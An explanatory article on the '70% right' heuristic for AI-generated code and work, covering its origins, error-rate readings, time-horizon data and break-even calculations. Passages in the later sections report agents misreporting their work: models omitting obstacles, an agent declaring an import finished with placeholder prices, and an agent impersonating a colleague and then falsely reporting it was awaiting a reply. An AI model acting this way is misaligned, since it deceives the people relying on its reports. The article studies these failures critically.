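# Treating generative AI output as partly correct: the "70% right" heuristic and the design of workflows around an assumed error rate

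## What does it mean to call AI output "70% right"?

Generative AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, code or images from a written request. Many software engineers advise treating their output as roughly 70% right, meaning that it is immediately useful but wrong or unfinished often enough that a person should check it before anyone relies on it. This advice developed among programmers between 2023 and 2025.

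A developer at an online shop might ask a model for a function that adds up the prices in a customer's basket. The code gives the correct total for a test basket of three items. But for a customer who has never put anything in a basket, the shop's database supplies null, a marker for a missing value, where the code requires an empty list, and the checkout page crashes. Addy Osmani's *The 70% Problem* lists this confusion of null with an empty list among the typical faults of AI-written code. It also lists security holes in plausible-looking code and race conditions, which are timing errors between simultaneous operations and may appear only under heavy load.

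A draft is the code as the model returned it, before anyone has checked or finished it. A defect is anything in a piece of work that would make its owner send it back on noticing, such as the crash. Developers usually submit a change to a shared codebase as a pull request, which colleagues review before anyone merges it. They also run verifiers, which are automatic checks that accept or reject a draft, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a second model that reviews code. If the shop's test suite contains only full baskets, every test passes and the missing case is a silent defect, meaning it triggers no visible failure. The catch rate of a check, human or automatic, is the share of defective drafts it identifies. An escaped defect is one that gets past every check and reaches the shop's customers.

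Many newer coding tools are agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, running programs and reading the results along the way, but their final output is still a draft.

### Where the figure came from

The reasoning behind the advice predates the 70% figure. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, set it out in March 2023 in *Cheating Is All You Need*. His employer, the code-search company Sourcegraph, published the essay, much of which promotes the company's new coding assistant. In an internal Sourcegraph poll on language models for coding, about two thirds of the answers were negative or indifferent. Developers elsewhere told Yegge that they could not trust a model's code because it might contain bugs.

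Yegge replied that they could not trust any code. A snippet from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, may have bugs, and so may a function copied from elsewhere in the same codebase or one that the developer has just written with care. Yegge argues that software engineering exists as a discipline for this reason, with its reviewers, unit tests, security scanners and staging environments, where a team tries out a release before customers see it. A model's draft can go through the same checks as any other code.

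This is a good answer to someone who would refuse such code outright, but it doesn't address how many defects the machinery has to handle. If reviewers catch four of every five bad changes, an increase from ten bad changes a week to fifty raises the number they miss from two to ten, even though they still catch the same share.

Yegge also estimated the productivity gain. If a model drafts code that is "80% complete/correct" and the developer fixes the last 20% by hand, the developer does a fifth of the work and is five times as productive. In general, a draft that finishes a share c of a task would multiply output by 1/(1 − c), which gives 5 at 80% and about 3.3 at 70%. This holds only if the last fifth of a task takes no more effort than any other fifth, and if finding the faulty part takes no effort. The phrase "complete/correct" also combines two different quantities. In Yegge's own demonstration,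 ChatGPT wrote a small function for the text editor Emacs that printed the opening paragraph of *A Tale of Two Cities* and coloured every word containing an "i" red. The function ran correctly the first time, so it was not an example of a partly complete or partly correct draft.

The 70% figure comes from Peter Yang's post on X about coding with AI as a non-engineer. *Beyond Vibe Coding* (Osmani, 2025) quotes the post in full. Yang wrote that AI got him 70% of the way, but the last 30% was frustrating because each step forward created new bugs that set him two steps back. He added, "If I knew how the code worked I could probably fix it myself."

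Osmani, then an engineer on Google's Chrome team, turned the remark into a general claim in a December 2024 essay also titled *The 70% problem*. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, republished it in January 2025. A networking blog had already recommended it in *Worth Reading* (2024) as a warning about letting AI write network device configurations.

Osmani described the "two steps back" pattern as a loop. A user tries to fix a small bug, and the model suggests a change that looks reasonable but breaks something else. The user asks the model to fix that too, and the fix creates two more problems. According to Osmani, non-engineers get stuck here because they don't understand how the program works and so can't reason about where a fault comes from. Someone who does understand it can break the loop early. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a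 Thoughtworks developer describes an agent that misdiagnosed a failed build in Docker, a system for packaging programs. The developer had enough experience to catch the mistake quickly.

From this Osmani drew the essay's most disputed claim, that AI tools help experienced developers more than beginners. He wrote that senior engineers constantly rework what the model gives them. They split it into smaller modules, add the edge cases it missed and question its design. Junior engineers, he argued, accept it more readily and end up with "house of cards code", which looks complete but collapses in use. Psychologists call the underlying habit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it.

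Later evidence does not support the claim as a statement about productivity. In field experiments by Cui and colleagues, summarised in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), AI assistance raised developers' output by 26% on average, and by more among those with short tenure. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found no significant difference between students, experienced developers and mixed groups, though with so few studies they could easily have missed one. Figures from Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents in early 2026 fit Osmani's claim better, but they measure who tries the tools rather than who gains from them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that senior engineers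 were more likely than mid-level ones to try GitHub's agent, while the odds for the two most junior grades were 13% and 14% lower.

The two sides may be talking about different things. The field experiments measured how much people produced, and a beginner who would otherwise work slowly has more speed to gain. Osmani was describing what happens to the code afterwards. A junior developer could well produce more with AI and also let more defects through.

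Osmani recommended three working patterns. In the "AI first draft" pattern, the model writes a basic implementation, and the developer then restructures it, adds error handling and writes tests. In "constant conversation", the developer starts a new chat for each task, keeps the context small and commits small changes often. In "trust but verify", a person reads all the critical parts of the generated code, automated tests cover the edge cases, and the team runs regular security audits.

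Nobody measured the 70% figure. Yang was summarizing a personal experience, and Osmani drew on observing "dozens of teams" but offered no data. Its meaning has since varied. In one chapter of *Beyond Vibe Coding*, Osmani says an assistant's first solution covers roughly 70% of the requirements; in the next, he says assistants take on about 70% of the grunt work and boilerplate. In a November 2025 talk that the software company Zed wrote up as *AI's 70% Problem*, the figure was "maybe 70% of the code". By January 2026, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Osmani had raised it to 80% or higher for some projects, though he added that the shift "isn't about percentages".

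Other people's figures are just as imprecise. *The final 10%* (Casel, 2026) describes how two non-technical Wall Street Journal columnists built an interactive article with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A speaker on the newspaper's podcast conceded that code might get you 90% of the way, while the in-house developer who worked on the article put it at about 80%.

Impressions of AI tools also tend to be more positive than measurements of them. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of coding assistants and found that results based on developers' opinions were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative ones. This is a reason to be cautious about any percentage based on how a project felt, although it does not show whether 70% is too high or too low.

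### Three readings of the number

"70% right" can mean that each draft is 70% complete, that 70% of drafts are right, or that a model handles 70% of the types of task well. People switch between these meanings in conversation without noticing, but each calls for different work. Suppose a model drafts all ten of the small jobs that the shop's developer has for the week: the basket total, a discount code, an export of orders to a spreadsheet, a password-reset email and six others of about that size.

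Suppose first that 70% is each draft's completion share, meaning how much of its task the draft finishes. The discount code works but never expires, and the export writes a file but garbles any address with a comma in it. All ten drafts need finishing, so the developer doesn't have to look for the bad ones. The remaining work would add up to three whole tasks if effort were spread evenly over each task, but Osmani says the last 30% takes longer than the first 70%.

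If "70% right" means that each draft is 70% complete, the figure can't be used to work out how often drafts are wrong. A developer who asked for finished work would find something to send back in all ten drafts, while one who asked only for a start might find nothing to send back in any of them. Yang's remark fits this reading, as does the "AI first draft" pattern, in which the developer expects to add to the draft.

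"70% right" can also mean that 70% of drafts are right. The error rate, q, is the share of drafts that contain a defect that matters, so here q = 30%. Out of ten drafts, seven are fine and three are defective, but nothing on the surface shows which three. The developer therefore has to review all ten to repair three, and spends most of the effort reading code that needs no change. The advice to "trust but verify" applies to this situation.

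Three bad drafts in ten is only an average. If drafts fail independently, a batch of ten contains exactly three bad ones about 27% of the time and five or more about 15% of the time. All ten are right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). If the ten drafts are parts of a single feature that works only when every part does, the feature will almost always need repairs.

On the remaining reading, the model is dependable on seven of the developer's ten types of task and unreliable on the other three. It might write exports and emails well but regularly get wrong anything that involves payments or two users acting at once. The developer can then decide, before any draft exists, to delegate the seven types and either do the other three by hand or delegate them under much closer supervision. This situation takes the least work of the three, provided the developer knows which types the model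 handles well. Developers usually learn this from earlier drafts that went wrong.

The last two readings can give the same error rate one week and different rates the next. If the model always succeeds on the seven good types and always fails on the three bad ones, a week with one job of each type has an error rate of 30%. A week in which eight of the ten jobs are of bad types, such as payments or simultaneous users, has an error rate of 80% with the same model and the same developer.

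### One number for many tasks

That example illustrates the main objection to the heuristic, that a single figure hides large differences between tasks. A model that gets 98% of one kind of task right and 42% of another averages 70% if the two are equally common. A developer who checks both with the same moderate care wastes time on the first kind and misses defects in the second.

Such differences are well documented. In a 2023 study of consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI helped with some tasks and did harm on others, a pattern they called a "jagged frontier." In software, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) cites research on the code-hosting site GitHub in which maintainers were less likely to accept agents' pull requests when the task was complex. The setting also matters, at least for productivity. Maier and colleagues found a large gain of 0.73 standard deviations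 in laboratory experiments with short, tidy tasks. The gain was 0.19 inside companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

An error rate also doesn't measure how bad the errors are. *It's time to be right* (Brooker, 2026), a talk by an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, sorts defects by frequency and severity. Frequent but trivial defects are tolerable in a one-off script or in the summary of an email about a children's soccer league. Rare but serious ones restrict a tool to experts, who can review and debug its output, and the debugging may take far more understanding than the building did. Two tools with the same q can therefore suit quite different people. The definition of q partly accounts for severity by counting only "a defect that matters", which excludes trivial faults, but it still counts a misaligned button that annoys the owner and a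 leaked password as one defect each.

Defenders of the heuristic can accept all of this and still argue that a developer facing a new model or an unfamiliar kind of task has no measurements yet and must decide whether to check the output. People already build systems around colleagues who are usually right. Birchtree's *Mostly Correct is Still Useful*, a blog post that takes up Yegge's argument, says a company would be foolish to release code without review and testing, whether a model or a human developer wrote it.

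A draft can also be useful when parts of it are wrong. *How I program with LLMs* describes a point in the day, usually after eleven in the morning, when the programmer knows what code to write but no longer has the energy to open a new file and look up the libraries. A first draft with some good ideas and some mistakes helps the programmer get going again.

This defence is a good reason to expect errors, but it doesn't support the 70% figure itself. It would apply equally well to 60% or 85%, because in each case the first step is to check the output before using it. It also doesn't support applying one number everywhere once evidence is available.

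Evidence can outweigh a default estimate quite quickly. Suppose a developer treats "70% right" as equivalent to ten earlier drafts, seven of them good, and then keeps a tally for each type of task. After twenty spreadsheet exports with 19 right, the estimate for exports is 26 out of 30, or 87%. After twenty payment functions with 8 right, the estimate for payment functions is 15 out of 30, or 50%. Once the tally for exports reaches 95 right out of a hundred, the estimate is 93%, and it would be 91% if the developer had started from a guess of 50%.

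## Does the figure still describe the models of late 2026?

The 70% figure is now too low for short coding tasks with a clear test of success, but it may still be too high for work that calls for judgment. The answer also depends on what the figure measures, because at some companies AI now writes most of the code while people are still involved in most of the changes.

### How much of the work AI does

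When Osmani raised his estimate from 70% to 80% in January 2026, he relied largely on what prominent programmers said about their own work. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that within a few weeks in late 2025 he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete to leaving 80% of it to agents. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the agent had written all of his code for more than two months, including 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before.

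These are unusually keen users, and one of them makes the product. Osmani's experience of 80% came from new side projects, and he found large existing applications "very different". He also cites a poll of 5,000 developers by the programmer Armin Ronacher, but he gives two incompatible accounts of the result. Early in the essay he says 44% of developers write less than a tenth of their code by hand, and later he says 44% write more than nine tenths by hand, so the poll as he reports it can't support either claim.

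Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025, and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Human developers review the AI-generated code.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how often that code needs human help. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. If an agent writes a 100-line change and an engineer rewrites one line, the change counts as needing a human even though AI wrote 99% of the code.

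The 88% figure is closer to the completion-share reading of "70% right", in which a person expects to add something to nearly every draft. It would be a mistake to treat it as an error rate, because an engineer who tells an agent halfway through which of two designs to use has steered it, even if nothing in the draft was wrong. The other 12% may still have been checked before reaching users, since a reviewer can approve a change without contributing to it. On the completion-share reading, the heuristic still holds at DeepMind, though the person's part may have shrunk from writing the last third of the code to making a few decisions about it.

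Even when a model gets less than 30% of the work wrong, fixing the errors isn't always quick. Osmani quotes Yoko Li on a feature that an agent got about 10% wrong. Li expected to fix it with five more minutes of prompting but was still working on it five hours later.

### How task length changes the error rate

The error rate needs different evidence, and the most detailed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long human experts take to complete a large set of tasks, mainly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in expert working time, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. The model itself may need far less time than the expert.

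Longer tasks contain more steps that can go wrong, so anyone who wants 80% success instead of 50% has to pick shorter tasks. METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a forum user's post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. If H is the 50% horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task and p is the chance that the model succeeds, then

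p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^k

where k sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals H, the odds are even. Success of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so GPT-5's two horizons give 4 = (137/25)^k, and k comes to about 0.81. Because k is below 1, quadrupling the odds takes a task more than four times shorter, in this case about five and a half times.

The same formula puts GPT-5's 70% horizon at about 48 minutes. So in 2025, "70% of drafts are right" would have fairly described a leading model on software tasks that take an expert most of an hour. The success rate would have been higher on shorter tasks and lower on tasks that take an afternoon.

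Horizons have grown quickly since then. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting that month that the leading model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarised press reports of the results. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with a little over every six months between 2019 and 2025.

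If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and k is the same as for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about 7 hours and the 70% horizon about 14. A current model would fail about 4% of the time on the 48-minute task that GPT-5 failed 30% of the time, so a default of 70% would be badly out of date for a developer who still delegates jobs of that size.

These numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test set contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need to complete them.

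The formula may also be wrong for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty for the models barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost steadily outside that range. If this estimate is right, splitting a half-hour request into several three-minute ones is unlikely to make each small draft much more reliable than the single large one.

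### Where models still fall short

METR's original tasks were mostly work that a program can check. AI companies train models heavily on such work by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success and is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm. The November update therefore included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

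Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models that lead its general index of capabilities. This finding covers each model's overall performance and doesn't give the share of drafts Epoch would have accepted. But it shows that a model can lead the benchmarks and still fall short of what a research organisation expects of its staff.

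These results fit the reading that a model is reliable on some types of task and unreliable on others. Suppose the online shop's developer has ten jobs in a week, of which seven are coding tasks of under an hour and three need the kind of judgment that METR tested. If the model fails 30% of the coding tasks and all three of the others, about 51% of the drafts are defective. If a newer model fails only 4% of the coding tasks and still fails the other three, the rate drops to about 33%. That is close to the old 30% figure, but nearly all of the failures now come from three jobs that the developer could have identified in advance.

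The codebase matters as well as the type of task. Osmani thinks 80% is most achievable in personal projects, prototypes and new products with small teams. In a mature codebase, many of the rules a correct change has to follow are unwritten. The shop's refund code may have to run before its stock count because of an undocumented accounting rule, which a model that sees only the code can easily miss.

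### How the mistakes have changed

Osmani also argues that the models' mistakes have changed from syntax errors, which stop a program from running, to conceptual errors. He quotes Karpathy's complaint that models make "wrong assumptions on your behalf and run with them without checking."

A developer at the shop might ask a model to add discount codes without saying whether a customer can combine two of them. If the model builds the feature for one code per order, the database table, checkout page and confirmation email will all depend on that limit, and the tests will still pass. The developer may not find out until several pull requests later, when the shop first runs two promotions at once. Osmani describes noticing such a mistake only when "five PRs deep", by which time the design is hard to change.

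He lists two other faults that don't stop a program from working. Agents write far more code than a task needs, sometimes 1,000 lines where 100 would do. They also leave in old versions of functions, delete comments, and alter neighbouring code unrelated to the request. Whether these are defects depends on the owner of the work. A shopkeeper who wants a working checkout page this weekend wouldn't reject it for having too many lines, but the engineer who has to maintain it for five years might. A benchmark that scores a draft by running tests counts it as a success either way, so the error rate in practice can be higher than the measured rate.

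Osmani gives no before-and-after counts, so the shift rests on his and Karpathy's experience. There is better evidence about how such a shift would affect repair work. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), a review of 126 studies, describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who used language models. The respondents found syntax errors among the easiest to fix. Misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases were hard to diagnose. Misunderstandings were also harder to repair than other faults, because the developer had to write a new prompt or rework much of the code by hand. If the easy faults have largely gone, repair work has fallen by less than the error rate.

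Research on agents supports the point about early wrong turns. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the step where each error began. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence.

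The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents fail or how often they recover from a bad start. Claude annotated the runs, many of which came from Magentic-One, a system that Microsoft released in 2024. Current agents may well use contrary evidence more often. Even so, the pattern shows why the last few steps of a long run are a poor place to look for what went wrong.

### Unfinished work that nobody reports

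A draft that is 90% complete is easy to finish if it comes with an accurate list of what is missing. Without the list, the user has to search for the gap, or may not know there is one.

OpenAI found in November 2026, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that in two tests its new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the problem depends at least partly on how a team sets up its tools.

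Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to import a supplier's catalogue, but the price file is missing. The agent builds the import with sample prices, the tests pass, and it reports that the import is finished. The draft is nearly complete, and the developer could fill the gap in ten minutes but has no reason to look for it, so customers may be the first to notice the wrong prices.

The software around a model can hide a failure too. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 Magentic-One runs and found that 26 ended when the agent in charge was crashed by a content filter, which blocks text that a provider considers unsafe. The surrounding program then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In another run, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, using a simulated company's chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone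 else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

### Will the heuristic expire?

People who expect the gap to close can point to the time horizons. The error rate on any fixed task has been falling fast, and Cherny predicts that models will also get better at writing tidy code and repairing existing faults. AI may also speed up its own improvement. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. This was a stronger claim than Google had made a month earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts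 of it.

The opposing argument is that as models improve, people trust them with longer tasks, which go wrong about as often as the shorter ones used to. In the calculation above, GPT-5 was right 70% of the time on 48-minute tasks, and a current model would be right 70% of the time on 14-hour tasks. A developer who moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would have seen no improvement in the error rate, despite getting far more work out of each draft.

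This argument depends on how fast people raise their demands. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so delegated tasks would have to become about ten times longer each year to keep the error rate constant. That seems unlikely to last in ordinary jobs. The shop has plenty of one-hour and one-day tasks but few that would take an expert six months, so its developer would run out of harder work to delegate. Laboratories and large software companies could continue for longer. Work that needs judgment is the stronger reason to expect humans to keep a share of the work, because models fall short on judgment tasks that people already want to delegate.

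Repeating a benchmark with newer models won't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect scores on fixed tasks to rise. A company would need to record how long a person would have taken to do each job it gives to a model, and whether anyone had to change the result. If the share of results accepted unchanged rises while the jobs stay the same length or get longer, the gap is closing. If that share stays flat while the jobs get longer, people are using the improvement to delegate harder work. If neither changes, better benchmark scores aren't carrying over to that company's work.

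Google could turn its 88% figure into this kind of evidence by publishing it regularly with the size of the changes. It would also have to separate the reasons a person stepped in. The 88% includes cases where an engineer repairs a faulty draft, chooses between two acceptable designs, or takes part because company policy requires it. Better models should make repairs less common, but the policy could keep the total high for as long as Google wants a person involved.

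## When does a partly correct draft save time?

A draft saves time when it takes less time to write the request, wait for the model, check the result and repair it than to do the task by hand. The error rate is only one factor, so a model that is wrong 30% of the time can save a lot of work on a long task and waste time on a short one.

Let H be the time a task takes without AI, P the time to specify it, L the time spent waiting, V the time spent checking and R the average time needed to repair a defective draft. If the person checks every draft and finds every defect, using the model pays on average when

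P + L + V + qR < H

Every draft takes time to specify, wait for and check, but only the share q of drafts needs repair. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models AI-assisted work using the same terms.

Sometimes the person has to throw a bad draft away and do the task by hand. Then R equals H, and the condition becomes P + L + V < (1 − q)H. If q is 30%, everything before the redo must take less than 70% of the unaided time.

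Suppose the online shop's developer would need 60 minutes to write the spreadsheet export by hand. With the model, the request takes 5 minutes, waiting takes 5 and checking takes 10. The total of 20 minutes is well under the limit of 42. A 30% chance of a full redo adds 18 minutes on average, so the export takes an average of 38 minutes instead of 60. The password-reset email would take only 15 minutes by hand, so its limit is 10.5 minutes. If the request takes 4 minutes, waiting 3 and checking 5, the average with redos is 16.5 minutes, which is longer than writing the email by hand.

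Rearranging the condition gives the highest error rate at which using a draft breaks even, (H − P − L − V)/R. This is 20% for the email and 67% for the export. A developer whose model got two exports in three wrong would still break even, provided they noticed every bad one.

The wait for a draft is entirely lost time only if the developer has nothing else to do. Agents can take a long time to finish a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, compared with about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who works on something else for those 40 minutes loses little time, apart from the effort of returning to the original task.

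### Why the last 30% can take most of the time

If 70% means that each draft is 70% complete, the time F needed to finish it replaces qR in the condition. If effort were spread evenly over the task, F would be 30% of the unaided time H, and the steps before finishing would again have to take less than 70% of H. F is usually more than 30% of H.

The gaps in a partly correct draft tend to follow a pattern. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) mentions early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a requested change to a large open-source project. However, they typically left out important documentation and tests, and broke the project's style rules. Such a change can be good enough for a demonstration, but the project's maintainers won't merge it.

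The person also has to read and understand the draft before adding to it, whereas a developer who wrote the first 70% by hand already knows how it works. If the missing part doesn't fit the draft's design, the person may then have to delete some of the draft.

Suppose the model does half an hour of the developer's work on the 60-minute export and leaves the handling of odd addresses and missing prices, which takes the other half hour. With the same 20 minutes for specifying, waiting and checking, the job takes 50 minutes, which is 1.2 times as fast as working by hand. Yegge's formula gives 3.3 times for a draft that is 70% complete.

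### A worked case from office work

The most detailed public numbers for the condition come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. They had 14 years of experience on average and based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled results from a model and a human professional.

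A professional needed 404 minutes per task on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a result. GPT-5 produced its version in about 4.5 minutes, about 90 times faster than the professional. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the headline claim that leading models were roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, and noted that this claim counts only the model's running time and fees.

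The graders rated GPT-5's result better than the professional's 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that an expert reviews each draft and redoes the whole task if the draft falls short. The average time is then

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the average is (4.5 + 109)/0.39, or about 291 minutes, and the speedup is 1.39. The table gives their results for four models. The last two rows apply GPT-5's times to higher success rates.

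| Share of drafts accepted | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| 29.1% (o4-mini) | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| 35.2% (o3) | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| 70% (hypothetical) | 1.72× | 2.49× |
| 100% (hypothetical) | 3.56× | 3.56× |

With GPT-5's times, the break-even success rate is 28%, because generating and reviewing a draft takes 28% as long as doing the task by hand. Below that rate, asking the model again adds more time than it saves, as the figures for GPT-4o show. Even a perfect model could make the work only about 3.6 times faster than doing it by hand, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result.

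Assuming a full redo probably makes GPT-5 look worse than it was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate drafts that had lost to the professional's version. The experts most often judged these drafts acceptable but not as good. They rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. If only the bad and catastrophic drafts needed redoing, they would make up at most 18% of all drafts, and the speedup from one try would be about 2.2. Lijo makes no assumption about how long repairs take and concludes only that the speedup lies between 1.12 and 3.56.

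Other simplifications favour the model. The calculation leaves out the time to specify the task. One try with GPT-5 saves 44 minutes on average, so an expert who needed 45 minutes to write the request would gain nothing. A shorter request would take less time to write, but when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The calculation also assumes that the review catches every bad draft, and it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

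The figure for repeated tries is also weak because it is calculated as if every new draft had the same 39% chance of success. If the model is good at some types of task and hopeless at others, an expert with one of the hopeless tasks will keep rejecting drafts. But as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, an expert can correct the request after each failure, which should raise the chance of success.

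These success rates are for 2025 models. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Part of the rise from GPT-5's 39% comes from counting ties, which the earlier figure excluded. OpenAI published no GDPval result for the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

If a tie is good enough, and generation and review take as long as they did for GPT-5, a success rate of 84.9% gives a speedup of about 2.3 from one try. Review then accounts for more than 60% of the time per task. Halving it would save 55 minutes per task, nearly as much as the 61 minutes saved if no draft ever needed redoing. But GDPval tasks come with full instructions and every file the worker needs, and Hong found that no current model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Both are reasons not to apply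 the 84.9% rate to office work in general.

### When faster work contains more errors

The calculation so far assumes that the person finds every defect. A poor check makes the work look faster, because nobody spends time repairing the defects it misses. If the shop's developer catches only half of the bad exports, the average time falls from 38 minutes to 29, and 15% of the exports go out with a defect.

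Lijo therefore argues that a study of time saved must also count the errors in the finished work. An auditor who doesn't know which results involved AI should examine the work done with it and the work done without it. Three quantities follow:

- Time saved is 1 minus the average time with AI divided by the average time without it.
- Extra escaped defects are the share of finished work that is defective with AI minus the share that is defective without it.
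- The break-even defect cost is the average number of minutes saved per task divided by the extra escaped defects per task.

When AI makes work faster but less accurate, it saves time overall only if fixing an escaped defect takes less than the break-even time, which is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the defect rate. In Lijo's example, AI cuts 18 minutes from the average task but raises the share of defective work by three percentage points, so the break-even time is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. Fixing a misplaced label on an internal chart would take far less than that, but putting right a wrong price on a shop's website may take longer.

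The consultants in the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues show what this looks like with real data. On ordinary consulting tasks that suited GPT-4, those who used it were about 25% faster and produced better work, so there was nothing to trade off. The researchers also chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo gives these results for it, along with the break-even costs:

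| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min | |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min | about 49 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 min | about 47 min |

Using GPT-4 on this task made sense only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. Redoing the task by hand until the answer was right would take about 45 minutes on average, given that unaided consultants also got it wrong 15.5% of the time. GPT-4 would therefore have saved almost no time even if someone had spotted each mistake immediately, before anyone acted on it. If a client had already closed the wrong store, the loss would have been far greater than 48 minutes of a consultant's time.

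The consultants who received the prompting overview were the fastest and the least accurate. Perhaps the overview made them trust GPT-4 too much. But the stakes in an experiment are low, and as Lijo points out, even people who knew exactly how unreliable the model was might have decided that careful checking wasn't worth the trouble. The published data can't distinguish between these explanations.

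AI can also improve work while slowing it down. In a trial Lijo cites, physicians with access to AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning. A tool that slows people down is worth using if the mistakes it prevents are serious enough.

### Trials with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR ran the best-known experiment on whether AI saves programmers time. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and collected 246 real tasks from them. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the leading models of early 2025.

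Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they believed they had been 20% faster. Economists had predicted a gain of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

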